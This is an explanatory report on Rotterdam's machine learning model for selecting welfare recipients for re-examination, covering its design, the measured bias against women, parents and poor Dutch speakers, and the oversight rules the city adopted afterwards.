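# Rotterdam's welfare risk model: the city's response and the Dutch policy aftermath

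## What did Rotterdam's welfare model do, and why did the city stop using it in 2021?

About 30,000 residents of Rotterdam, the second-largest city in the Netherlands, live on social assistance (*bijstand*), the minimum-income benefit that Dutch municipalities pay and check. From 2017 to 2021 the city used a machine learning model to help choose which of them to call in for a check. The Rotterdam court of audit, which independently audits the city's government for the elected council, criticised the model in April 2021, and the city stopped using it that year. In March 2023 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the magazine WIRED and several Dutch outlets published an analysis concluding that the model discriminated. Some later accounts confuse the order of these events, which makes it harder to tell what caused what.

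### From personal data to an interview

Anyone on social assistance has to report changes in their household or finances. The city also checks periodically whether the benefit still fits their circumstances, which is called a re-examination (*heronderzoek*). *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023), a letter from the city executive (the mayor and aldermen) to the council, explains the procedure. A municipal income adviser interviews the person and works the same way whether a risk score or a random draw selected them. Other staff handle suspected fraud, acting on a tip or some other concrete signal.

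The person being checked may find the distinction hard to see. A re-examination can end with the city stopping the benefit or claiming money back. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*, the technical account behind the 2023 stories, also describes home visits in which investigators reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

Rotterdam checked up to 6,000 people a year, according to *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), a WIRED story supported and republished by the Pulitzer Center, an American journalism funder. The model selected about 1,000 of them. The city chose the rest at random or by theme, such as single men in a particular neighbourhood. It told the interior minister that it used the model because it could not check everyone within a year or two. The minister passed this on to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, in *Vragen van het lid Leijten* (2022).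 The city also argued that a score would spare people at low risk some of the paperwork.

The city produced the scores using patterns that a computer found in past cases. The version in use in 2020 and 2021 drew on 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, each with a label for whether the investigation had found something wrong. According to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), the city's own report on building the model, the project team defined such a hit broadly, as any case in which the city had reclaimed money or had changed or ended the benefit, so a forgotten form and a concealed income got the same label. The team considered predicting only deliberate fraud but decided against it, because it could not always tell from the files whether someone had acted intentionally.

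The model used 315 variables for each person, including age, gender, district, relationship history, children and command of Dutch. Of these, 54 came from caseworkers' own judgements, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), the other WIRED story on the model. The software turned a caseworker's comment into a 1 and an empty field into a 0, so a note that someone showed a desire to achieve results had the same effect as a note that they showed none.

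The model calculated risk with a gradient boosting machine, which combines many decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions (is this person a woman? does she have children?) that ends in a number. Rotterdam's model had 500 trees with up to nine questions each, and each new tree was built to correct the errors of those before it. The model added up the trees' numbers and rescaled the total to give a risk score between 0 and 1. Because the answer to one question determines which questions come next, being a woman could raise one person's score a lot and another's hardly at all.

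The city then ranked everyone by score and treated the top 10 percent as high risk. Staff screened the list for unnecessary re-examinations before inviting anyone. On average, the city called in about 1,000 people a year from the top of the list. They were then interviewed, and a human decided what happened to their benefits.

### Building it, and how well it worked

The project began in August 2016, with the consulting firm Accenture and Hogeschool Rotterdam, a local university of applied sciences, as contractors. One early version appeared to do well partly because its data dated from after the investigations. It relied on the rule that people living in Suriname or Breda were often on benefits unlawfully, but investigators had most likely entered those addresses themselves after discovering them. The team also tried an early version that used only year of birth, sex and country of birth,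 which predicted no better than picking at random.

A pilot ran from January to August 2017, and the city took over development when Accenture's contract ended in 2018, which probably explains why some accounts date the model from 2017 and others from 2018. In the pilot, about 40 percent of the re-examinations of high scorers led the city to end a benefit or reclaim money, compared with 30 percent in a control group. The city ended benefits for 22 percent of the 151 high scorers and 9 percent of the control group. From these figures, it estimated that it would save about €2 million a year if the model chose about 3,000 people annually.

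The model scored 30,000 people and did beat a random draw, but about six in ten of the people it ranked highest went through a re-examination that ended in neither. A later internal evaluation, which Lighthouse Reports obtained, found the model 50 percent more accurate than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, reviewed the model's performance curve for the journalists and called it "essentially random guessing". Both can be true because the curve covers the whole range of scores, and a model that sorts most people badly can still do somewhat better than chance among the highest scores.

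### SyRI and the childcare benefits scandal

By 2021 Dutch politicians had two reasons to be wary of such systems. One was SyRI, a national system that linked data from several government bodies to produce lists of households for fraud checks. Rotterdam announced a trial that would use data on every household in two neighbourhoods (Gemeente Rotterdam, *Inzet SyRI in Bloemhof en Hillesluis*, 2018). Mayor Ahmed Aboutaleb ended the trial in the summer of 2019 because "it went too far" (DutchNews.nl, *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law*, 2020). In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI violated the right to private life, and criticised its secrecy.

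The other was the childcare benefits scandal. The tax office wrongly accused more than 20,000 families of fraud, and many fell into financial ruin. The Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021. The tax office had used a machine learning model as one way to pick parents for investigation, but it remains unclear how much of the damage the model caused. Amnesty International concluded in October 2021 that the tax office's risk profiles had led to racial profiling, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021).

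### The audit of April 2021

The Rotterdam court of audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam) published *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") on 15 April 2021, three months after the Dutch government fell. The study covered the ethical use of algorithms across the city government, with the welfare model as a case study.

The general findings were that Rotterdam had no complete list of the algorithms it used and nobody with final responsibility for them. Developers and users did not coordinate enough. The city also did not evaluate whether its algorithms did better than the older methods they replaced, which is striking because the welfare project had run a control group in its pilot.

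The auditors were more critical of the welfare model. They could not trace what choices the city had made on ethical questions, and they found that people on benefits could not see what part the algorithm played in their invitation. They also warned that the model could produce biased outcomes through a proxy variable, a characteristic that stands in for another, and gave poor literacy as an example. A model with no data on ethnic background can still select on it indirectly by using a characteristic that correlates with it. The auditors judged that the city had not done enough to prevent this.

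Rekenkamer Rotterdam made six recommendations on responsibility, transparency and fairness for existing and future algorithms. The city executive accepted all six, and a plan dated 26 July 2021 set out who would be responsible for high-risk algorithms (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2021).

But the city did not concede that the model was biased. It pointed to an earlier review by its internal auditors, who had found that the developers had thought carefully about preventing bias, and said the input contained no legally protected characteristics such as nationality. The interior ministry's state secretary relayed this to parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet* (2021). The reassurance was weak because, although nationality may well have been absent, the model's inputs included gender and marital status, which Dutch equal treatment law also protects. Richard Moti, the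 alderman responsible, nevertheless insisted that year that there was no bias in the input or the output.

The union federation FNV, which had helped bring the SyRI case, and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten thought the executive's answer lacked urgency. In a letter to the council four days after the audit, FNV (2021) and its partner asked for an immediate halt to risk profiling in social security until it was clear whether and how the city could do it lawfully. They argued that such systems mostly find mistakes, and that a city which knows someone reads poorly should help with the forms before putting them on a risk list. The executive had defended the model by saying that it reduced the burden on other recipients. The two groups replied that sparing the rest of the population does not repair the biased treatment of one group. They also told the council that poor literacy automatically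 moved a person up the list, which overstated the auditors' finding that there was a chance of bias.

The audit report was the Rotterdam court of audit's own, with recommendations addressed to the city executive, and the state secretary treated it as such when he answered parliament. The Pulitzer Center's version of *Inside the Suspicion Machine* attributes the city's decision to an external ethical review that it wrongly says was "commissioned by the Dutch government". WIRED's companion story names the right body. The mix-up probably arose because the Netherlands Court of Audit (2021), a national institution with a similar name, had published its own study of algorithms in central government that January.

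### When the model stopped, and why

The city executive told the council in 2023 that it had last used the algorithm in 2021, so the year is certain, but sources disagree on the month. According to *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*, an article in the trade publication Gemeente.nu, the city switched the model off immediately after the audit. That conflicts with the state secretary's answers of 3 June 2021, which still described the city as inviting people on the basis of their scores. Asked to have the project stopped at once, he replied that municipalities were themselves responsible for obeying the law. Lighthouse Reports dates the decision to mid-2021 and WIRED to late 2021. The safest reading is that the city stopped in the middle of the year or later. The interior minister was still writing about the model in the present tense in March 2022, which suggests that the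 stop was not well publicised.

The city told Lighthouse Reports that it stopped using the model because its own tests had found bias it could not remove. It had changed the selection of variables four times, and it accepted that the model could never be entirely free of bias or the appearance of it. Annemarie de Rotte, the city's director of income, said the city had tried to remove some proxies for ethnicity after the audit, but others remained. The audit has also been given as the reason, and the two explanations are reasonably consistent. The auditors had asked for safeguards, which left room for a repaired model, and the city stopped when the repairs failed. It put the model on hold and began work on a replacement.

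The Lighthouse report can't have caused the city to stop using the model in 2021, since it was published more than a year later, in 2023. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) write in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that Rotterdam discontinued the model in 2023 after the report, but a table in the same chapter gives its years of service as 2018 to 2021, and 2021 is the correct end date.

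### What the journalists measured in 2023

The auditors had warned that the model might be biased. Lighthouse Reports and its partners could measure the bias because they had the model itself. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), they sent more than 100 freedom of information requests across a dozen countries, and of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code. Facing possible legal action, the city also handed over the finished model. It refused to release the training data, but it sent charts summarising the data in a file that also contained the real records, without names or other direct identifiers. The city later said that this should not have happened.

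The journalists counted a person as flagged if their score fell in the top 10 percent, the city's own threshold, and ran two kinds of test. The simpler one asks whether two groups are equally likely to be flagged:

P(flagged | group A) = P(flagged | group B)

A gap between two groups' scores may not come from group membership itself. For example, women might score higher than men because the women in the data are younger. So the journalists also made two copies of the data, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, left everything else unchanged, and scored both. Any difference between the copies' scores must come from the gender field.

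Language produced some of the largest gaps. People who had not passed the Dutch language requirement for benefits were almost twice as likely to be flagged as those who had, and still more than 1.5 times as likely when only that field was changed. When all the Dutch proficiency variables were set to poor, people were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged as when they were all set to good. These figures quantify the auditors' proxy problem. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards selecting people by language as indirect discrimination by origin.

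Parents were a little more than twice as likely to be flagged as people without children, but much of that gap came from other characteristics common among parents. Women were 1.25 times as likely to be flagged as men, though this result is less certain. In an artificial dataset that the journalists built as a cross-check, men were slightly more likely to be flagged in the simple comparison, although changing gender alone still raised women's scores. Age affected scores more than any other variable, with younger people scoring higher, but the training data included too few young people. It had 52 people under 27, while a representative set of the same size would have had about 880. In the most extreme comparison, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

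Pepita Ceelie, a 61-year-old Rotterdam resident with a chronic illness, tried a reconstruction of the model for the Pulitzer Center story. The city had called her in because of her score in 2021, and took more than five months to close the case without finding anything wrong. The reconstruction began with an imaginary average person, who scored 0.3483. Entering that she had no plan for finding work raised the score to 0.4174. Twenty years in the same home lowered it to 0.3891, and living outside central Rotterdam pushed it back above 0.4. Changing the gender from male to female then raised it to 0.5123. Adding her son and her divorce brought it to 0.643, which counted as high risk. Across the whole dataset, changing gender alone moved the average score by only about 0.02. The change was roughly five times as large for Ceelie because the model's decision trees branch, so the effect of one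 answer depends on the others.

The journalists could not test whether the model was wrong more often about some groups than about others, because the city declined to share the outcomes of past investigations. Young people or parents may really have had more irregularities in their benefits. The city may also have scrutinized them more in the past, since the training data included people picked through anonymous tips and themed checks. The model would have reproduced the pattern in either case.

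## How did the city answer the journalists, and what became of the replacement model?

Most of what outsiders know about Rotterdam's risk model comes from the city. In August 2021 Richard Moti, then the alderman for work and income, wrote a public letter on how the city was following up the audit. An appendix listed the model's variables with their relative importance and marked those the city had removed that year. Van Schie and colleagues later based their analysis on that list.

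By December 2021 the journalists had the source code, which is the subject of Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*. The city also gave them its evaluations of the model and the handbook that its data scientists used. It released the model file only after a year of negotiations, according to Feathers in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, a column for the American news site The Markup. The journalists received the training data only by mistake.

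Other authorities mostly refused such requests. They typically argued that disclosure would lead to more fraud or that the technology was proprietary, according to Lighthouse Reports. Dutch authorities also cited privacy, according to *Undertones*, a Global Voices newsletter. Feathers wrote that US agencies gave the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit, their contracts for a fraud detection product. The contracts promised validation tests, but when the center asked for the results, it got no reply or was told they were confidential. Rotterdam could less easily cite a supplier's trade secrets, because it had taken over development from Accenture in 2018.

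Lighthouse Reports put Rotterdam at the centre of its series because the city had shared its code, although Lighthouse did not consider the city's practices especially novel. Cities that refused to share their code avoided the same scrutiny. Global Voices found that many people who criticised the algorithm online also praised Rotterdam for sharing it. Some of the coverage was unfair. Feathers wrote that the city had used the algorithm to deny tens of thousands of people their benefits, but the model only selected people for interviews.

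Moti had denied the bias in 2021, but the city no longer did. Annemarie de Rotte, its director of income, admitted to the journalists that its repairs had fallen short. By the summer of 2023, Tim Versnel was the alderman responsible, and the debate had shifted to what happened to people after the model selected them. On 5 September 2023, the executive sent the council two letters about this, in which it defended the re-examinations but did not dispute the journalists' measurements.

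### From "paused" to "stopped"

Gemeente Rotterdam told the council that it built the replacement model without contractors, using its own team of data scientists, privacy specialists, a data analyst, a project leader, a policy adviser and line managers. The team also consulted other experts, including in "ethics sessions", but the executive did not explain who attended these or what came out of them.

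On 27 June 2023 the executive told the council by letter that it had decided to pause development. *Een pakkans van 100%* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023) gives the letter's title, which translates roughly as "proposal to settle the undertaking on pausing development of the risk model". An undertaking (*toezegging*) is an alderman's promise to councillors, so the executive had probably discussed the pause with them before sending the letter.

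Three weeks later the newspaper AD, citing the city, reported that Rotterdam had called off the new system. J.M. Nunnely, a councillor for the liberal party D66, then asked whether the city was working, or had worked, on a new version of the algorithm. The executive answered "no", which was true of the present. But a few lines later it mentioned the new model whose development it had paused, so it should have said that the city had worked on one.

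The documents support "paused" for 2023. By July 2024 the city had stopped developing an improved model, according to *Re-examining benefit recipients*, its entry in the Algorithm Register, where Dutch government bodies publicly describe the algorithms they use. The city gave bias as its reason. It had investigated whether the model used information that could be related to nationality or origin, such as language skills, and could not rule out discrimination. It concluded that developing an algorithm that fitted its policy was "currently not possible", which leaves room for another attempt.

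The entry still read the same in August 2026. This suggests that work has not resumed, but it is weak evidence because the city does not seem to update the entry carefully. The entry still lists an external supervisory committee as expected at the beginning of 2022. It also gives February 2022 as the old model's end date, although the executive told the council that the city had last used the model in 2021. Both dates could be right if the city made its last selection in 2021 and formally closed the project a few months later.

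In the entry, at least in the English version, which is a machine translation, the city wrongly says that the algorithm did not process information that could directly lead to discrimination, "such as nationality, age or health status". Age was by far the most important variable on Moti's list, with an importance of 100, compared with 15 for a variable about the Dutch language requirement and 10 for being a woman. The model also used psychological problems and the number of days someone was exempt from applying for jobs on medical grounds, until the city removed both variables in 2021.

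The variables the city kept may help explain why the repairs failed. It removed sex and several language variables but kept the number of children, the length of the current relationship and the age at first childbirth. It calculated age at first childbirth by subtracting the age of a woman's oldest child from her own. If only mothers have a value in that field, a model can identify them without a field for sex. Removing that field too would help, but others among the hundreds left may well correlate with motherhood.

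Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation, convened an independent committee on the Rotterdam case. The committee advised that a city could, under strict conditions, use algorithmic profiling to select welfare recipients for re-examination (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*). It accepted age, missed appointments and living arrangements as criteria, but rejected sex, neighbourhood, poor literacy, number of children and a caseworker's view of how assertive someone was. It also considered Rotterdam's type of model too complex to explain to the people the model selected.

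A model that met those terms would be far simpler than the old one. But the committee was judging what would be acceptable, and did not settle whether such a model would select people better than a random draw.

### The privacy regulator's letter

In July 2023 the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) wrote to the city. It disapproved of the city's methods and asked for clarification, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *AP slams municipality of Rotterdam for fraud detection* (2023), a news item that drew on AD's reporting. The authority also asked whether the city would compensate people, and how many, and gave it until early September to reply.

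PONT Data&Privacy wrote that the authority had told Rotterdam it was not allowed to link citizens' data to uncover fraud. The actual objection was probably narrower, because Dutch municipalities routinely do this through the Inlichtingenbureau, a national data hub. PONT also stated as fact that Rotterdam had violated discrimination rules and privacy law, but a written request for clarification is not a ruling. It dated the end of the old system to June 2023, when the city had actually paused work on the replacement.

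The union federation FNV also seems to have confused the two models. It reportedly claimed that the city had screened thousands of people with the new system, but the executive described that system only as in development, so the claim more likely fits the old one. FNV's Maureen van der Pligt welcomed the regulator's involvement and feared that people would get an asterisk after their names, as in the childcare benefits scandal. She said the city should stop at once rather than continue with some adjustments. By then the city had paused the adjustments too, but FNV still wanted to protect the people affected and said it would look into a lawsuit.

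Nunnely also asked the executive why the regulator was receiving such signals. The executive replied that this was not for the city to interpret. It saw the request as a chance to be "completely transparent" again, as it said it had been with the auditors and Lighthouse Reports. Rotterdam had been more open than the other cities the journalists approached, but "completely" is an overstatement, because the city released the model file under legal pressure and the training data by mistake.

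The executive did not mention compensation in either of its September letters, possibly because its position was that nobody had been wrongly labelled a fraudster.

### Is a re-examination a fraud investigation?

The executive insisted that it is not, because the city has no sign of anything wrong when it invites someone. It added that most irregularities are mistakes and that correcting them early is in the recipient's interest.

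The city's figures partly support this. Re-examinations found irregularities in 13.8 percent of cases in 2022 and 10.6 percent in 2023, according to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Beantwoording technische vragen commissie WIOSSAN*, a set of answers to a council committee. Investigations prompted by a report about someone found irregularities in 36 percent of cases in 2022, but the two procedures clearly deal with different groups of people. After the city dropped the model, nearly nine in ten re-examinations found nothing wrong.

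But the city had called the project "analytics uitkeringsfraude", or benefit fraud analytics. In 2021 it said that the algorithm estimated the risk of fraud rather than detecting it, according to the government's answers to the Tweede Kamer (2021). The city would seem to have had little reason to rank people by their risk of fraud for an interview that had nothing to do with finding it. The project's name was not quite accurate, since the model's training labels did not separate fraud from honest mistakes. The executive now defended the checks on the grounds that they mostly find mistakes. FNV had made much the same point in 2021 as an argument against risk profiling.

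El Aazani and colleagues agree that a re-examination is formally not a fraud investigation. After consulting residents who had been through one, they concluded that an invitation can come across as an accusation and that people find it stressful. Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two whom the journalists traced through the model, told them that repeated investigations had harmed her mental and physical health, although she had done nothing wrong. The city's distinction did not protect her, though one account cannot establish how common such harm is.

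The committee thought the city's description could become true if practice changed. It suggested training staff to offer help, treating a mistake as a failure of the system before punishing anyone, and perhaps paying people a small sum for cooperating. For its advice, it assumed that re-examinations were closer to strict control than to a service.

### Equal interviews and unequal selection

The executive also said that every interview follows the same procedure. That may well be true, but it does not affect who gets an invitation, which is what the journalists had measured.

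Suppose two groups of 1,000 people are equally honest, and 14 percent of each group have something wrong with their benefit. If the city calls in 100 people from the first group and 50 from the second, perfectly fair advisers will find, on average, 14 irregularities in the first group and 7 in the second. They will also needlessly interview 86 people in the first group and 43 in the second.

The city argued in its register entry that the chance of bias was limited because the model only decided whom to invite. In this example, however, the invitations produce all of the inequality. The city also rebuilt the model every year with the latest results, so each year's selection influenced the next. El Aazani and colleagues recommend including random samples, partly to break such feedback loops.

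### Algorithms in fraud investigations

The executive told the council, "No algorithms are used for fraud investigations." Yet in the same letter it listed two forms of fraud detection, one of which was matching the city's data with that of other organisations. For example, the Inlichtingenbureau can list people who earned a wage while receiving a full benefit.

Such a match is a simple comparison and has little in common with the risk model, so whether the executive's statement is true depends on what counts as an algorithm. It is wrong by the standard of Midden-Groningen, another Dutch municipality, which lists its use of the Inlichtingenbureau under "impactful algorithms" in the Algorithm Register.

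The risk model could also have led to fraud investigations indirectly. Income advisers carried out the re-examinations, and the executive named them among the main sources of reports about possible fraud. An adviser re-examining someone with a high score could therefore notice signs of fraud and report them. The executive gave no figures for how often this happened.

The city was expanding its fraud investigations at the time. D66 had asked about a newspaper article on Versnel's aim of a "100 percent chance of being caught", and the executive answered that this meant investigating every situation that a professional flags. It had set aside an extra €400,000 for investigators and wanted to complete 700 investigations in 2023, compared with 279 in 2022. The 2022 figure appears to be too low, because the city later told the committee that there were 441 investigations that year, of which 279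 followed reports from residents. It counted 874 for 2023, so the number roughly doubled in the year that the city paused the replacement model.

### Was anyone wrongly labelled a fraudster?

The executive said that nobody was wrongly labelled a suspect. This follows from its definitions in a narrow sense, because if a re-examination involves no suspicion, an invitation to one cannot label anybody. It added that investigators look for evidence in a person's favour, and consider whether the person knew about a rule and whether the city had informed them properly. These are real safeguards, but they apply once a fraud investigation has begun and have little bearing on someone like Imane. The executive offered no figures on complaints or successful appeals to support such a sweeping claim.

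The city later saw room for improvement in how it reclaimed benefits. In January 2025, De Rotte's department reported on a list of measures in Gemeente Rotterdam's *Zorgvuldig terugvorderen* ("reclaiming with care"). They included always having a face-to-face conversation and giving people guidance after an irregularity, which suggests that staff had not always done so. However, the measures concern how the city recovers money and do not show that the risk model led to wrongful accusations.

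### Did the bias start with the model?

Van Schie and colleagues argue that the model continued a much older way of judging people on benefits. From the 1970s, Dutch welfare reforms increasingly tied support to efforts to find work, and politicians often portrayed those who could not comply as exploiting the system. Ideas about the proper family also influenced who seemed to deserve help. The chapter cites the historian Chelsea Schields, who traced some of these ideas to publicly funded research from the 1970s that linked Surinamese and Antillean families with single motherhood and reliance on welfare.

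The researchers then compared this history with Moti's list and found many familiar criteria, such as relationships, number of children and age at first childbirth. They conclude that officials could have spotted the problem before the launch by reading the list of variables with the history in mind. This would have been much quicker than the journalists' tests, which needed a finished model.

The argument is persuasive about the choice of variables, but less so about their effects. An importance figure shows how much a model relies on a variable, but not whether the variable raises or lowers someone's score. The journalists had to run tests to establish that. The history also does not prove that Rotterdam's developers had these ideas in mind. The training data, which reflected the city's past investigations, was probably a more direct influence on the model.

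If so, pausing the replacement model removed only one way for the bias to take effect. Residents and officials still decide whom to report, and someone also had to choose whom to check in the city's themed checks. Selecting people at random avoids these judgements but means calling in more people whose benefits are in order.

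## What checks on algorithms did Rotterdam introduce, and have they worked?

In 2021 the Rotterdam court of audit found that nobody had final responsibility for the city's algorithms. The city asked the consulting firm Berenschot to design a set of checks. *Governance voor de verantwoorde toepassing van hoog-risico-algoritmen in de gemeente Rotterdam* (Wierenga, Verbeek and Al-Saqaff, 2021) proposed that high-risk algorithms be subject to these checks as well as the existing privacy and data rules. The council adopted the new rules in 2022, and they differed little from Berenschot's design, according to *Werken aan verantwoorde algoritmisering* (Wieringa, Elschot and colleagues, 2023), the city's evaluation of its own system.

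### From proposal to register

If the welfare department wants a new algorithm for selecting people for re-examination, the official in charge of that work, whom the city calls the process owner, must first check whether the rules apply. They cover any algorithm that turns data into a result with consequences for the city or its residents. That includes a calculation someone builds in Excel to decide who gets energy support first, but not Excel itself.

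The process owner then answers three questions:

- Is it impossible to explain fully and briefly to an average Rotterdammer how the algorithm works?
- Does the city act on the result without a human assessing it first?
- Is it conceivable that the city will treat people or businesses unjustly as a result?

An algorithm counts as high-risk if the answer to any of the questions is yes or in doubt. The old welfare model would have counted as high-risk on the first and third questions, although staff did look through the model's list before inviting anyone. The European Commission's draft AI law, published that spring, used a fixed list of risky uses instead. Wierenga and colleagues preferred questions because such a list would keep changing and because questions make staff think for themselves. But with questions, two officials can classify the same algorithm differently.

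A high-risk algorithm needs a human rights impact assessment, in which the people involved discuss how it could affect residents' rights. If it uses personal data, staff also do a short privacy check to see whether they need a full data protection assessment. The city's algorithm experts and an adviser on data and ethics help with this. An external board may also advise, especially if the technique is new or the risk is hard to judge.

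Neither the experts nor the board can block a proposal. The department decides, and its alderman answers to the council. The alderman for work and income would therefore be politically responsible for a new welfare model. The alderman who oversees the city's information services is responsible for the technical quality.

The algorithm then goes into an internal register, and the city adds it to a public one once the information is complete. Berenschot wanted the register to send an automatic reminder when a re-evaluation was due. The city now aims to re-check high-risk algorithms every six months and the others every year. It told councillors in April 2025 that it had started doing so, more than three years after the rules took effect (Gemeente Rotterdam, *Rotterdams politiek-bestuurlijk waardenkader algoritmes 2025*, 2025).

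### The city's own evaluation

For the July 2023 evaluation, Wieringa and colleagues interviewed staff and judged whether each part of the system had a procedure on paper, whether staff used it, and whether it worked. Most of the progress was on paper. Training material existed, but staff hardly used it. The three risk questions left too much room for interpretation. The human rights assessments were too optional, and follow-up was weak. Staff sometimes found it hard to answer councillors' questions about algorithms, partly because of what the evaluators called fear in the organisation.

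The internal register listed 33 algorithms, of which 18 were low-risk and seven high-risk. Four needed more information, and the city had archived the other four. Staff had completed four human rights assessments, two were in progress and four were planned. They would not finish one of the assessments because the city had stopped developing the algorithm.

Eighteen months into the new system, the public register listed only six algorithms, just one of them high-risk. The city may still have been developing some of the unlisted ones, which would be a fair reason to leave them out.

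### An advisory board without power to supervise

The executive created the advisory board in June 2022 through Gemeente Rotterdam's *Instellingsbesluit Algorithm Advisory Board* (2022). The board has five to seven members, who may not be councillors or city employees. They meet behind closed doors at least twice a year, and their advice is not binding. Berenschot had wanted the board to check whether staff followed the procedures and did the assessments well, but the executive gave it only an advisory role.

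Between August 2022 and December 2023, the board held four regular meetings and made 42 recommendations, according to its first annual report, Gemeente Rotterdam's *Jaarverslag Algoritmeadviesraad 2022-2023* (2024). The city had rejected one, to consider from the start of the design process how an algorithm could promote public values, because it considered this a political choice. The report has no count of how many of the other 41 the city carried out.

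The board's fees for the whole period came to about €11,900, and its members wrote that they had time for only minimal preparation. They also worried that outsiders would mistake the board for a supervisory body. The city had trouble filling the post of algorithm expert, which changed hands three times. The city regarded all the board's advice as public but had found no suitable place to publish it. The advice appeared on the council's website because the data protection authority had asked the city for it.

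In April 2023 the board discussed how the work and income department could check an algorithm for bias. To test whether a model disadvantages people of a certain nationality, the city needs data on people's nationality, and using that data intrudes on their privacy. The city was considering synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate real ones. The board could not say whether this was acceptable, because it lacked expertise in synthetic data and its lawyer was ill that day.

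The board warned that a bias check is "no holy grail", because some bias always remains, and that politicians have to decide how much is acceptable. It also told the city to examine the project's assumptions that there was a great danger of fraud and that AI could help to solve it. The project was probably the replacement model, which the city paused ten weeks later. If so, the board's doubts may have contributed to the pause. The unfinished human rights assessment may have concerned the same model.

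### "Kleur bekennen" and the reply

At the council's request, the Rotterdam court of audit investigated again, and in May 2024 it published *Kleur bekennen* ("showing your colours"). According to Gemeente.nu, the court identified more than 60 potentially risky algorithms, some of them very advanced. That is nearly twice as many as the city's entire internal register listed ten months earlier, although the auditors may have used a broader definition. By mid-September 2024 the city's public register had grown to 20 entries, eight of them high-risk.

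This was better than most Dutch municipalities had done. Only about 90 had published anything in the national register by then. Entries were still incomplete two years later, according to Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), whose title describes purchased algorithms as a blind spot.

Marjolein van Asselt, director of the court of audit, told the council that internal oversight was weak and that it was unclear how officials estimated risks. The city had also not yet kept its promise to involve residents in developing algorithms. Her main objection was that civil servants were making ethical choices that belong to politicians. The city later gave a milder account, saying the auditors had found no clear gaps apart from the missing political framework. Both accounts can be right if the procedures existed but worked poorly, as the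 city's own evaluators had found.

Maarten Struijvenberg, the alderman for finance and organisation, answered in a letter to a council committee on 2 October 2024. He had planned two sessions for councillors to choose and rank values for the use of algorithms, but now proposed a single session based on an existing national code with thirty values. He had consulted Albert Meijer, the advisory board's chair and a co-author of the code. He disclosed this in the letter, but having co-written the code made Meijer a poor choice to judge whether the city should adopt it.

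At the session in February 2025, officials proposed seven values, including effectiveness, privacy and non-discrimination. Councillors kept all seven and suggested several more, and officials merged those that overlapped. The council approved the resulting values in October 2025.

The auditors had wanted politicians to say which values should weigh most. The city decided that it could not rank them because the right balance differs from case to case, which is a reasonable view. But directors and aldermen still have to settle each conflict themselves, such as when a welfare model serves effectiveness at the expense of non-discrimination.

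### The framework for 2025 to 2028

Versteeg (2025), in *Rotterdams Algoritmekader 2025-2028*, asked the council that same month to adopt revised rules. The reasons were the second audit, the board's advice, the city's own experience and the EU's AI Act, which takes effect in stages.

Much of the change comes from the AI Act. Staff now also have to determine whether an algorithm is an AI system and, if so, which of the law's categories it falls into. They must stop a prohibited system immediately. A high-risk system needs logs and a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules. The city's obligations also depend on its role. It is usually a "deployer" if it uses a supplier's system, but it becomes a "provider" if it builds a system or substantially changes one. Rotterdam was building the replacement model itself, so it would have been both provider and deployer.

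The city also keeps its own high-risk category for algorithms with a large impact on people, whether or not they are AI. This is useful because a simple points system can be as unfair as machine learning.

Other changes respond to earlier criticism. In 2021 Rekenkamer Rotterdam found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms beat older methods. For every algorithm, staff now have to consider the alternatives, including not using one, and set performance targets with a deadline. High-risk algorithms also require a "reflective approach to bias", a phrase from the board's advice of April 2023. This means weighing different kinds of evidence, such as outside reviews and the views of the people affected, rather than just completing a checklist.

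Most of the detail will be in twelve guides on subjects such as bias, explainability and purchasing. Officials write these, and the council receives them for information. Versteeg argues that the field changes quickly and that the council already made the political choices when it approved the values. But the values include no limit on how much bias the city will accept, so officials may again have to set one in the guide on bias.

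### Could a new model pass?

A new model for selecting re-examinations would almost certainly count as high-risk, since it would affect people's rights. The advice of El Aazani and colleagues, the independent committee that examined the Rotterdam case, is the best indication of what such a model could look like. The committee's five members included Amsterdam's ombudsman, an alderman from Tilburg and two legal and technology scholars. The city did not commission the advice and does not have to follow it.

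The committee judged 17 possible criteria and accepted six: age, missed appointments, living arrangements, reminders to hand in information, participation in a programme to help people into work, and the cost-sharing rule, which lowers the benefit of people who share a home with other adults. The eleven it rejected included ADHD, visits to a psychologist, the sector someone had worked in and a professional appearance.

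The committee rejected criteria for several reasons. The law can forbid the use of some, such as mental health. Others, such as poor literacy or a postcode, might be proxies for origin. A criterion could also depend on a caseworker's opinion, go out of date quickly, as work experience does when the job market changes, or have nothing to do with whether someone's benefit is correct. The committee accepted missed appointments because it saw them as a sign that someone was not cooperating enough.

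Some of these judgements are open to question. The committee defended using age by pointing out that cities already exempt people above pension age from re-examinations. This hardly justifies calling in 25-year-olds more often than 50-year-olds, as the old model did. Missed appointments and reminders could also work as proxies, because someone who reads Dutch poorly is probably more likely to overlook a letter. The committee said that its list was a suggestion and that cities should weigh each case.

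It also wanted cities to change the criteria regularly and to use random samples alongside profiling. A random sample breaks feedback loops and shows how common mistakes are in each group, however often the model selects that group. The city can then see whether the model is singling out people who make no more mistakes than others.

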